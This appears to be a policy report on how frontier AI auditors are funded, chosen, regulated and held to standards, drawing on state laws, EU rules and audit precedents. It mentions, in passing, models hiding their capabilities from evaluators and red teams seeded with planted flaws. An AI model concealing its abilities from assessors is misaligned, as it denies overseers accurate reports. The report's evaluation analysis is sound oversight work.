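Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, so that no company chooses or directly pays its own auditor. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to select and pay assessors, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, could provide the initial money. Assessors would have to show experience in red-teaming and good internal security, and would switch to assessing a different company after a set period.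 They would have a protected channel for reporting attempts to interfere with their work.

The proposed contribution is 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Six such companies would contribute $60 million to $300 million, while auditing all six at $5 million each would cost $30 million. The fund could therefore afford repeat tests and training for new auditors, and would probably run short of experts before it ran short of money. But capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge, because a developer that rents its computers from another company might pay very little, however dangerous its models were.

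A pooled fund removes the auditor's incentive to please one client, but the fund's managers still have to keep the contributors happy. If one company paid $50 million and five others paid $10 million each, the largest contributor would provide half of the fund's income. If contributions were voluntary, that company could threaten to leave after a harsh report. All the contributors might also prefer lenient audits, although each would presumably like its rivals to face strict ones.

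A government levy would stop developers from leaving. The law would set the rate, and a public body would collect the levy and assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing. Developers would still have a reason to lobby against the body's budget or its choice of auditors, so the law should fix the rate for several years at a time.

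Under public funding, developers contribute nothing directly. The UK AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, enough for dozens of AAL-2 audits. But a government that wants to attract AI companies, or wants its own companies to win an AI race, may not welcome a damaging report. The findings also may not be published. Brundage and colleagues describe public reports of government assessments as uncommon and limited, though they credit the UK institute with sharing more than most.

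A compulsory levy with assigned auditors looks like the best of these schemes, because it takes all three powers from the developer without charging taxpayers. The public body could choose at random among qualified firms and appoint one for, say, three years. A developer could object to a firm that advised one of its rivals, but would have to give its reasons, and only the public body could dismiss the auditor.

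Assigning auditors creates other risks, since a firm that doesn't have to compete for work may become lazy or try to please the body that assigns it. That body would therefore need to repeat some of the tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and stop assigning work to firms that missed too much.

### Licensed verifiers in a regulatory market

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would let developers choose their auditors but have government supervise the auditors. Their *Regulatory Markets* (2023) expands a proposal from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Under it, government sets the required outcomes and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve them. Every developer must buy the services of one, but can choose which and can switch. The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete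 on leniency, because one that fails to achieve the required outcomes can lose its licence.

Hadfield and Clark apply this idea to red-teaming for biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would decide which red-teaming companies' methods justify high confidence that attackers can't use a model to get significantly closer to making certain toxins. The experts would keep checking these companies' work and make the requirements more specific as they learned more. Hadfield and Clark expect the guaranteed demand to attract investors, as well as engineers, whom governments struggle to recruit.

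*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects to this arrangement. It argues that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, which would give those organisations a financial reason to relax their standards. Hadfield and Clark foresaw the problem and warn that private regulators might help AI companies cheat. They also warn that a market with only two or three developers could hardly support several competing regulators, and they cite the failures of the credit rating agencies before 2008 and of the underfunded government oversight of Boeing.

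They answer that government must be willing and able to revoke licences. This could work for self-driving cars, one of their other examples, because accidents are frequent enough to show which regulators are failing. Catastrophes are much rarer. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% under a strict verifier and 2% under a lax one. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then about 90% under the strict verifier and 82% under the lax one, so the government could learn very little from a clean record. It would have to judge verifiers by repeating their tests, and for that it would need its own experts and access to the models.

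How the government pays verifiers matters too. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market in which AI companies can see how carefully a verifier works before they decide whether to behave safely, and compares several kinds of government payment. In a simplified version, let *g* be the payment, *c* the extra cost of careful work, and *d* the chance that the government discovers a danger that a careless verifier missed.

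A flat payment gives the careless verifier *g* and the careful one only *g* − *c*, so it rewards carelessness. A bounty for each unsafe company sounds better, but companies behave safely when they face a careful verifier, which then has nothing to catch and loses *c*. Bova and colleagues recommend always paying verifiers except when they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found. Careful work then pays if

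d × g > c

If careful work costs an extra $200,000 and the government discovers 25% of misses, the payment has to exceed $800,000. The model includes 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, far more than there are in frontier AI, so its results may not apply there exactly. But it gives a good reason not to pay auditors by the number of faults they find.

Government could also keep licensing verifiers but assign them to developers itself. That would answer the essay's objection but remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want. Easy switching is the weakest part of their proposal, because a developer can leave a verifier for being strict as easily as for being expensive.

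### Giving the choice to insurers

The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. A developer would pay a premium, and the insurer would decide how to assess the risk, perhaps by hiring an auditor. If the developer's AI caused harm, the insurer would pay the victims up to the policy's limit. The insurer, as the auditor's client, would lose money if the auditor missed a danger, so it should want accurate findings.

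Suppose an audit leads to a repair that cuts the yearly chance of a full payout by one percentage point. On a $300 million policy, this saves the insurer an average of $3 million a year, which more than pays for a $1 million audit. On a $2 billion policy, it saves an average of $20 million a year.

Nuclear power offers a precedent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants, and adjusts premiums according to what its inspectors find. It has a monopoly on certain compulsory cover. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) notes that a mutual, an insurer owned by the nuclear utilities, competes with it for some other kinds of cover.

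Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) give the main replies in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, drawing on the record of insurance against cyberattacks. Insurers had little data on how often attacks happened or what they cost. Attackers also kept changing their methods, and an unexpected wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. AI insurers would face similar problems, and one widely used model could cause losses for many customers at once.

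Insurers also compete for clients. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers still rely on questionnaires because a more thorough assessment could upset customers. Premiums mostly depend on a company's revenue or industry, so better security often earns no discount. A developer that can choose its insurer could look for the one with the easiest audit and regain much of the power insurance was supposed to take away.

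Trout agrees that a badly designed requirement would fail. If many companies had to buy small policies, insurers would probably compete on price and wait to learn about the risk from losses. The largest developers could insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would have no reason to challenge them. He would require only the few frontier developers to insure against specific catastrophes, for about $2 billion or more, and forbid them to do so through their own subsidiaries.

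No ordinary insurer is likely to sell that much cover. Trout expects a few insurers to offer policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, with annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit, but thinks cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. Government could encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide joint cover if they didn't. Either way, there would probably be only one insurer, so developers couldn't shop around.

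Trout argues that mutual insurers have a good record in other industries because members who pay for each other's accidents have a reason to prevent them. But frontier developers would own the insurer that chose their auditors, and they might agree to keep standards low. Trout admits that a monopoly insurer could benefit from low standards if courts judged developers by normal industry practice. He prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took the usual precautions.

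Trout replies to the concern about pricing that a government agency would struggle to measure these risks too. An insurer that can't calculate a precise premium can still refuse cover until a developer adopts a particular safeguard. AI could produce both risks that insurers anticipate and risks that they don't. Trout argues that insurers have priced rare risks fairly well when they knew what to look for, as with nuclear accidents, but have suffered ruinous losses from dangers they hadn't considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

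Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from wider use of AI insurance, though it didn't fund his research. He and one other person from the company also co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' paper, which says that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but they are relevant to a discussion of conflicts of interest.

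If a catastrophe caused $50 billion of damage, an insurer with a $2 billion limit would pay 4% and have no financial reason to prevent the rest. An essay in Noema makes the same point about developers, which can't lose more than they own, and suggests punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Catastrophe bonds could raise more money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors would put up collateral and receive regular payments from the developer for taking the risk. But investors would also need someone reliable to assess that risk.

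Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. If a developer doesn't have to pay for a particular harm, its liability insurer doesn't either, and has no reason to pay for an audit.

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that independent verification would allow insurance markets to emerge (Fortune, 2026). The history of cyber insurance partly supports this argument. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, that market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would have let insurers reduce risk as well as price it.

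The two ideas would work better together if insurers used audits without choosing the auditors. A public body could assign an auditor, paid from the levy, and the insurer could use the full report to set its premium. The developer could still change insurers to get a better price, but the new insurer would receive the same audit report.

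## What do laws and official agreements require of AI auditors?

No American law yet stops frontier developers from choosing their own auditors. Illinois is the only state that requires them to have independent audits, and those start in 2028. California has written rules for auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. Six companies have promised the White House that outsiders will assess their safeguards. A bill in Congress would license auditors nationally. In Europe, most leading developers have signed a code that calls for outside tests of their riskiest models.

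All of these texts call for "independent" checks, but the meaning of "independent" varies among them. They also differ on who needs an audit, what the auditor examines, who sees the report, and what happens if the findings are bad.

### Illinois audits the company's own promises

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. That month, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted that neither California nor New York required independent audits. California's newer laws don't require them either.

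The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, which results it treats as dangerous, and how it responds. From 1 January 2028, it must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with these duties.

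The Act lists ten topics that a framework must address, but the developer sets its own thresholds. The auditor therefore mostly checks whether the company kept promises it wrote itself. Suppose company A promises that its filters will stop 99.9% of requests for help with biological weapons, but they stop 99.5%. Company B promises 95% and stops 96%. Out of 10,000 such requests, A's filters let through 50 and B's let through 400, but only A has broken its promise and could face a fine.

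A developer can also weaken a commitment before an audit, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Zhu's comparison of safety frameworks shows that developers were weakening their commitments well before anyone audited them.

The Act defines an auditor as independent if neither it nor the developer has a financial interest in the other and the audit fee doesn't depend on the result. The Act doesn't specify whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest. It also doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep a client, or require a cooling-off period for staff who move between the auditor and the developer. The audit report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit, so readers would at least learn about some of these ties.

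The rules on access are better. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. But the Act doesn't mention interviews with staff, and its whistleblower section protects employees who report to the state, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but doesn't list the auditor. An employee who volunteers information to an Illinois auditor may therefore have no more protection than OpenAI's researchers had when they talked to METR.

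The auditor gives the report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, explain its redactions as far as it safely can, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If those officials ask to see the auditor's report, the developer may redact that copy too, removing trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general would probably need a subpoena or a lawsuit to see what was removed.

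The Act sets no penalty for an unfavorable audit report. However, the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework or for skipping the audit, and a report that describes "material deviations" would be useful evidence. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues think a reasonably thorough audit might cost $1 million or more, so the fine for skipping a first audit could be no more than the audit would have cost. Bad publicity would probably deter a developer more than the fine.

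The first report may also take a while, because the 30-day deadline begins when the developer receives the report and the Act doesn't say when the auditor has to finish.

### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors.

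Under SB 813, a state agency must publish the criteria for designation by January 2028. Applicants will have to show expertise in assessing AI risks and propose the methods they would use. The agency must also decide when to suspend or end a designation, for example because of conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. But the law states that it does not require any developer to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit.

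CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the successive drafts, shows how the incentives to volunteer for certification disappeared. An early version would have let developers use certification as a defence when sued over harm caused by their AI. A later version instead presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. This is probably for the best, because legal protection would have given developers even more reason to look for a lenient certifier, but it leaves them little reason to pay for a strict one.

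The definition of independence also changed. One draft excluded any organisation with "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. The enacted criteria mention only operational and management dependence, and they allow payment at market rates as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. This was realistic, since few private auditors could survive without fees, but the law doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer.

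AB 1405 regulates a wider group. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls a company needs in order to comply with state AI law must first register. A red team that only tests what a model can do would apparently not need to register.

Registered auditors have to follow more detailed rules than those in Illinois:

- They must not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
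- They must not audit their own work, so Apollo Research probably couldn't audit safeguards that rely on its software.
- They must not assign anyone who worked on the audited subject for the client in the past 12 months.
- Individual auditors must not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), earlier drafts of the bill would have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted rule lets auditors apply for a job with the client within days of finishing an audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

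Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic shows how much the wording matters. Under California's rule, a reasonable person might well expect that relationship to impair Accenture's judgement. Under the Illinois rule, the question is whether a sales partnership gives either company a "financial interest in the other party", which a court might have to decide.

The auditor gives its report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's access or evidence, so a board of directors could learn that managers had withheld something. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, but neither law requires a developer to act on an unfavorable report.

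### The European code asks for outside tests

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. The code's safety chapter covers the most powerful models. The Act presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the Illinois threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

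Developers that signed the chapter agree to let independent outsiders evaluate such a model, in addition to running their own tests. These are evaluations of specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, rather than audits. The outsiders need expertise in the danger in question and good information security, and must not depend on the developer financially or operationally. The developer has to give them enough access, time and other resources.

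One of two exemptions lets a developer skip the outside tests for a particular danger if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. This makes sense for a small update, and a clearly more capable model shouldn't qualify. But the developer makes the comparison itself, at least at first.

The other exemption applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. The code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. With only a few dozen organisations in the field, some searches will fail despite a real effort, but a developer could also offer such poor terms that no serious evaluator would apply. The code asks a developer that finds no evaluator to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which is sensible but hard for anyone else to check.

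The developer reports the results to the Commission's AI Office, along with any available reports from the outside evaluators, while the public may get only a summary. Under the code, developers also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to models after release, and not to retaliate against them for publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators act responsibly.

If the results are bad, the developer uses its own criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. But since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and fine a company that breaks the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. A company that breaks the code doesn't automatically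 break the Act, but it would have to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

The accord of 29 September 2026 is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its signatories agreed to have controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside check, and a board committee that oversees all of this. The outsiders are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

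The accord doesn't define independence or say how often the assessments should happen. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets a company choose the narrower service. For example, OpenAI counts its agreement with Goodfire towards the accord, though Goodfire will mainly help with monitoring and debugging. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to meet and set standards themselves.

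The assessor reports to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure someone fixes any problems. This gives assessors a better route to the board than many have had. But the accord doesn't call for publication, and nobody can enforce it. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

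Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already proposed such a law on 23 July. Their FRONTIER Act would set national rules on independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed the proposal for outside audits.

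According to Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that has promoted the approach, the bill adopts a version of Hadfield and Clark's model of licensed private verifiers. The verifiers would judge whether a developer had adequately reduced catastrophic risk. This is a much better question than whether the developer kept its own promises, but it is harder to answer.

Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If that describes the bill correctly, the government would often have to wait for the danger to grow before it could make a company fix the problems in a bad report.

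The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, so the bill could displace the Illinois audits before they begin. Neither chamber of Congress is known to have voted on it, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. If it lapses, its sponsors could reintroduce it.

The table compares the five as of December 2026. A dash means that no source cited here gives that term.

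| | Who needs an outside check | What the outsider examines | Test of independence | Who receives the report | After a bad report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | No financial interest either way, no contingent fee | Developer; the state and the public get redacted copies | Possible lawsuit by the attorney general | Law, with audits from 2028 |
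| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Controls needed to comply with state law | No relationship likely to impair judgement | The client | Nothing automatic | Law, with designation criteria due by 2028 and registration from 2029 |
| EU code | Signatories with the most powerful models | Specific dangers of the model | No financial or operational dependence | Developer and AI Office | Developer reconsiders the risk; the Commission can investigate | In effect, voluntary |
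| White House accord | Six signatories | Whether controls work as intended | None given | Board committee | Committee oversees repairs | Signed, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Larger frontier developers | Whether the developer has adequately reduced catastrophic risk | Government licence | — | — | Bill |

### How platform audits worked in Europe

None of these audits has happened yet, so the best evidence about them comes from older laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits to those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

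Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The article sets three main limits on the auditor. The auditor must not have sold consulting or other non-audit services related to the audited matters to the platform in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to in the 12 months after it. It can't audit the same platform under the law for more than ten years in a row. Its fee can't depend on the result.

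These limits go further than the Illinois Act, but they are weaker than they sound. In the first round, EY audited Google and Meta, whose financial accounts it also audits. This is legal because the ban covers only non-audit services. Ten years is also a long time to keep a client, since Gujarat's auditors were limited to three years and still filed false reports.

The platforms published the first reports in late 2024. KPMG audited TikTok, the consulting firm FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, which specialises in assessing AI systems, audited Wikipedia. The auditors could rate a platform's compliance as positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the rating is anything less than positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain what it will do instead. Platforms must send the complete report to the Commission but can redact the public version.

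Some auditors, including FTI in its report on X, did give paying clients negative findings. But auditors wrote that many of the law's terms had no settled meaning, so they often relied on benchmarks the platforms had chosen. For example, the law requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner without specifying a number of days. In some reports, auditors gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was already investigating, which were presumably among the matters readers most wanted conclusions about.

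Critics had predicted some of this. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), when the law was still a draft, that auditors who depended on platforms for business could end up serving the platforms' interests. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, argued in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that audits push companies to focus on what they can easily count and document, even if that does little for users.

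The audits also haven't replaced the regulator's own work. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts it had verified. The Commission had published its preliminary findings on this in July 2024, before any audit reports came out, so the first audits did not uncover the violations behind that fine. They may still have led platforms to fix other problems quietly.

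### How New York City's hiring audits failed

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the results. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the software. During the audit, the auditor also must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either.

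The auditor must calculate the share of each group that the software selects, then divide each share by the highest one. If the software selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law requires comparisons by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability, and it doesn't require the auditor to check whether the software picks good employees. This law lets an employer keep using the software even after publishing a very low ratio, although the employer might lose a discrimination lawsuit.

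For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer with no report might not use such software, might think a human makes the real decision, or might be ignoring the law, and outsiders can't tell which. An employer whose audit went badly also has an incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, so the published results may be better than average.

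*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked with the law. It concludes that the law didn't define its key terms clearly, including what makes an auditor independent, so auditors, software vendors and employers had to decide among themselves what the terms meant.

The city did little to correct this. A December 2025 review of enforcement by New York State's comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also made test calls about the law to the city's helpline, and operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place.

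The comptroller's review was like a back-check in Gujarat, except that it tested the regulator instead of the auditors. The department seems to have lacked the expertise or the motivation to check properly, even though it wasn't taking money from the employers. No rule about the auditor's independence could have fixed those problems.

### Where a legal duty helps

The Illinois Act applies above a fixed amount of computing power and revenue, so developers have less room to argue that they aren't covered than they do under New York's law. This makes New York's law a weak precedent for Illinois on the question of coverage. From 2027, large frontier developers must file yearly statements with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Once audits begin, readers can check which developers on the list have published a report, and journalists and the attorney general can ask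 about any that are missing.

A legal duty also prevents a developer from cancelling outside assessment altogether when it becomes inconvenient. That is a big improvement on the voluntary agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic, which the companies could decline to renew. But an Illinois developer, though required to hire an auditor, can hire a different one next year, so an auditor may have as much reason as before to fear losing the client. A guaranteed market will also attract new firms, which may be the most lenient, as with New York's garages.

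A voluntary assessment can examine more than a compulsory one. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR examined whether the company's models were dangerous and whether its methods would have detected the danger. An auditing firm could satisfy the Illinois Act by comparing a developer's framework with its records, without testing any models, and truthfully report that the developer had "substantially complied". If developers come to see the legal minimum as enough, they may offer less access than they do now.

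The Illinois Act leaves room for a better audit. It requires a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, and audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If a future standard for AI audits required adversarial tests, an auditor who skipped them would have trouble claiming to meet it. No such standard is generally accepted yet, so the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to interpret these terms, as auditors did in New York and Europe.

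Illinois could fix one weakness with a short amendment requiring developers to give the state their complete audit reports, as platforms in Europe must give theirs to the regulator. The Act already exempts unredacted audit reports from the state's freedom of information law, so officials could keep the secrets in them confidential. The state would also need staff who could understand the reports and repeat some of the audit work. It can charge large developers for the cost of administering the Act, which would give it a way to pay these staff, and it has about a year to hire them before the first audits begin.

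## What standards should AI auditors meet, and who should check the auditors?

Assessors, developers, researchers and standards bodies have written documents that could become the basis for the auditing standards Illinois law calls for. The table lists the four most relevant.

| Document | Written by | Covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations | Outside evaluations of AI systems | Binds only assessors who adopt it |
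| ISO/IEC 42006 | ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | Firms that certify a company's procedures for managing AI | Doesn't cover tests of a model |
| Guidance on third-party assessments | Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body | How developers use outside assessors | Describes practices without requiring them |
| AI Assurance Levels | Brundage and colleagues | Audits of a whole company | Still a proposal |

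### Independence

SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published examples of how it applies the standard. The examples fall under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and sensitive information.

To limit conflicts of interest, SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on its results, gives developers no organisational or financial control over its work, and discloses its funding and other relevant ties. But it sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, so an assessor can apparently follow AEF-1 and still take money from the developer it assesses.

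In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out larger gaps in the standard. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An assessor owned by a competitor of the developer must disclose the ownership, but the standard doesn't expressly bar the competitor from controlling the assessor. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and founds an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

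Assessors could close most of these gaps by adopting older professions' rules, such as a cooling-off period and a duty to report job offers. But no rule for assessors can stop them from hoping for future access, because the developer decides whom to invite back.

An earlier essay, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces how the forum's members share staff, board members and donors with one another and with the AI industry. The chief executive of one group, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. These ties make agreement between assessors less informative, though they don't show that anyone is lenient, since former employees can be a company's harshest critics. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning that evaluators and developers'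 staff often share social circles and have similar ideas about AI risk, which could create an ideological "monoculture".

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) offers a partial remedy by asking developers to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. This would work better if some of the organisations came from outside the forum's network.

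ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter about consulting. It builds on the general rules for certification bodies, which forbid a certifier from advising a client on the management system it certifies. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar AI assessors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

### Competence

Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier must show that its auditors understand both AI and management systems. This requirement is useful for certificates like the one Schellman gave Anthropic, but someone who can judge whether a company keeps proper risk records may be unable to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do.

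Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to take proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories. Where possible, the testers would mix simulated cases into ordinary work so that the evaluators couldn't tell which were tests. For AI, an overseer could plant known flaws in a model and count how many a red team finds.

Proficiency test results would help readers interpret a clean report. In the earlier example, a clean report from a team that finds 30% of serious flaws lowered the estimated chance of a flaw only from 50% to 41%. If tests showed that the team finds 90% of such flaws, the same report would lower the estimate to about 9% (0.05/0.55). But a team that finds nine of ten planted flaws could have a true success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

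Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each approval to certain kinds of work. A firm that is good at assessing AI tutors for schools would need separate approval to test a model's hacking ability.

### Access

Following AEF-1, SecureBio tests model versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and also asks for versions without safety filters. It discloses which versions it received and says publicly if its access was inadequate.

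This is a good rule for honest reporting, but it doesn't make a developer provide anything. SecureBio's four days with Astra fell far short of the 20 that AEF-1 suggests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) leaves the timing and depth of outside assessments largely to developers and says they should choose whatever is likely to produce "meaningful test signals". It also says outside assessments should complement internal ones, never replace them.

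*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the contract cover access rights, security, independence and legal protection. It warns that a developer with too much control over an assessor's notes could undermine the assessment. For example, a developer that can read the notes each day can anticipate what the assessor will ask about the next day.

The assessor also needs computing power and a say in how to score the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) looks at joint tests by governments, including one of AI agents that Kenya joined. Kenya got its access through the exercise, and public records don't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. The paper proposes giving every participant its own access and computing power, and letting each one lead on at least one type of harm. A small assessor that works through a larger partner's system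 is in much the same position as Kenya.

### Method

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three uses of outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can also test its conclusions with their own methods, or supplement its staff with expertise it lacks, for instance by designing a biology test. Supplementary work may improve a developer's tests, but it doesn't provide an independent opinion on them.

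The guidance explains well what a confirming assessor should look for. Repeating a test can reveal that a small change in wording changes the score. Reviewing the method can show whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. The Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a threshold, which would catch the kind of clustering that exposed Gujarat's auditors. But developers wrote the guidance and describe it as a record of their practices, so it sets no requirements that anyone could fail to meet.

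Government bodies have also avoided prescribing particular tests. NIST, the US standards institute, decided not to recommend specific methods in its draft AI testing standard because methods are changing too fast. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. In August 2026, NIST invited comments on a broad framework that evaluators can adapt to many kinds of AI, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the EU, produced the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), but it covers only automated evaluations.

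Even without an accepted set of tests, a standard can require assessors to show that their own tests work. SecureBio keeps some tasks private and checks whether models do worse on them than on tasks it has shared. If a model scores 80% on the shared tasks but 50% on equally difficult private ones, it has probably learned from the shared tasks or something similar, and the higher score is a poor measure of its real ability. Kalkar and colleagues would also require assessors to disclose when they have been asked a question that no reliable method can answer.

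### Reporting

The remaining AEF-1 headings mostly concern reports. On autonomy, SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing. On transparency, it reports which tests it ran, the tools and settings it used, which versions of the model it tested and for how long. It withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property. Developers see the draft and can flag confidential business information, but they may not redact a result for being unfavourable. If SecureBio removes anything, it says whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

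These rules are hard to reconcile with some contracts. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An assessor that has promised to keep editorial control would break that promise by signing such terms, and could lose the work by refusing them. AEF-1 would therefore be much stronger if developers signed it too. Transluce's partial solution is to use AEF-1 as a template for documenting the conditions it works under at OpenAI.

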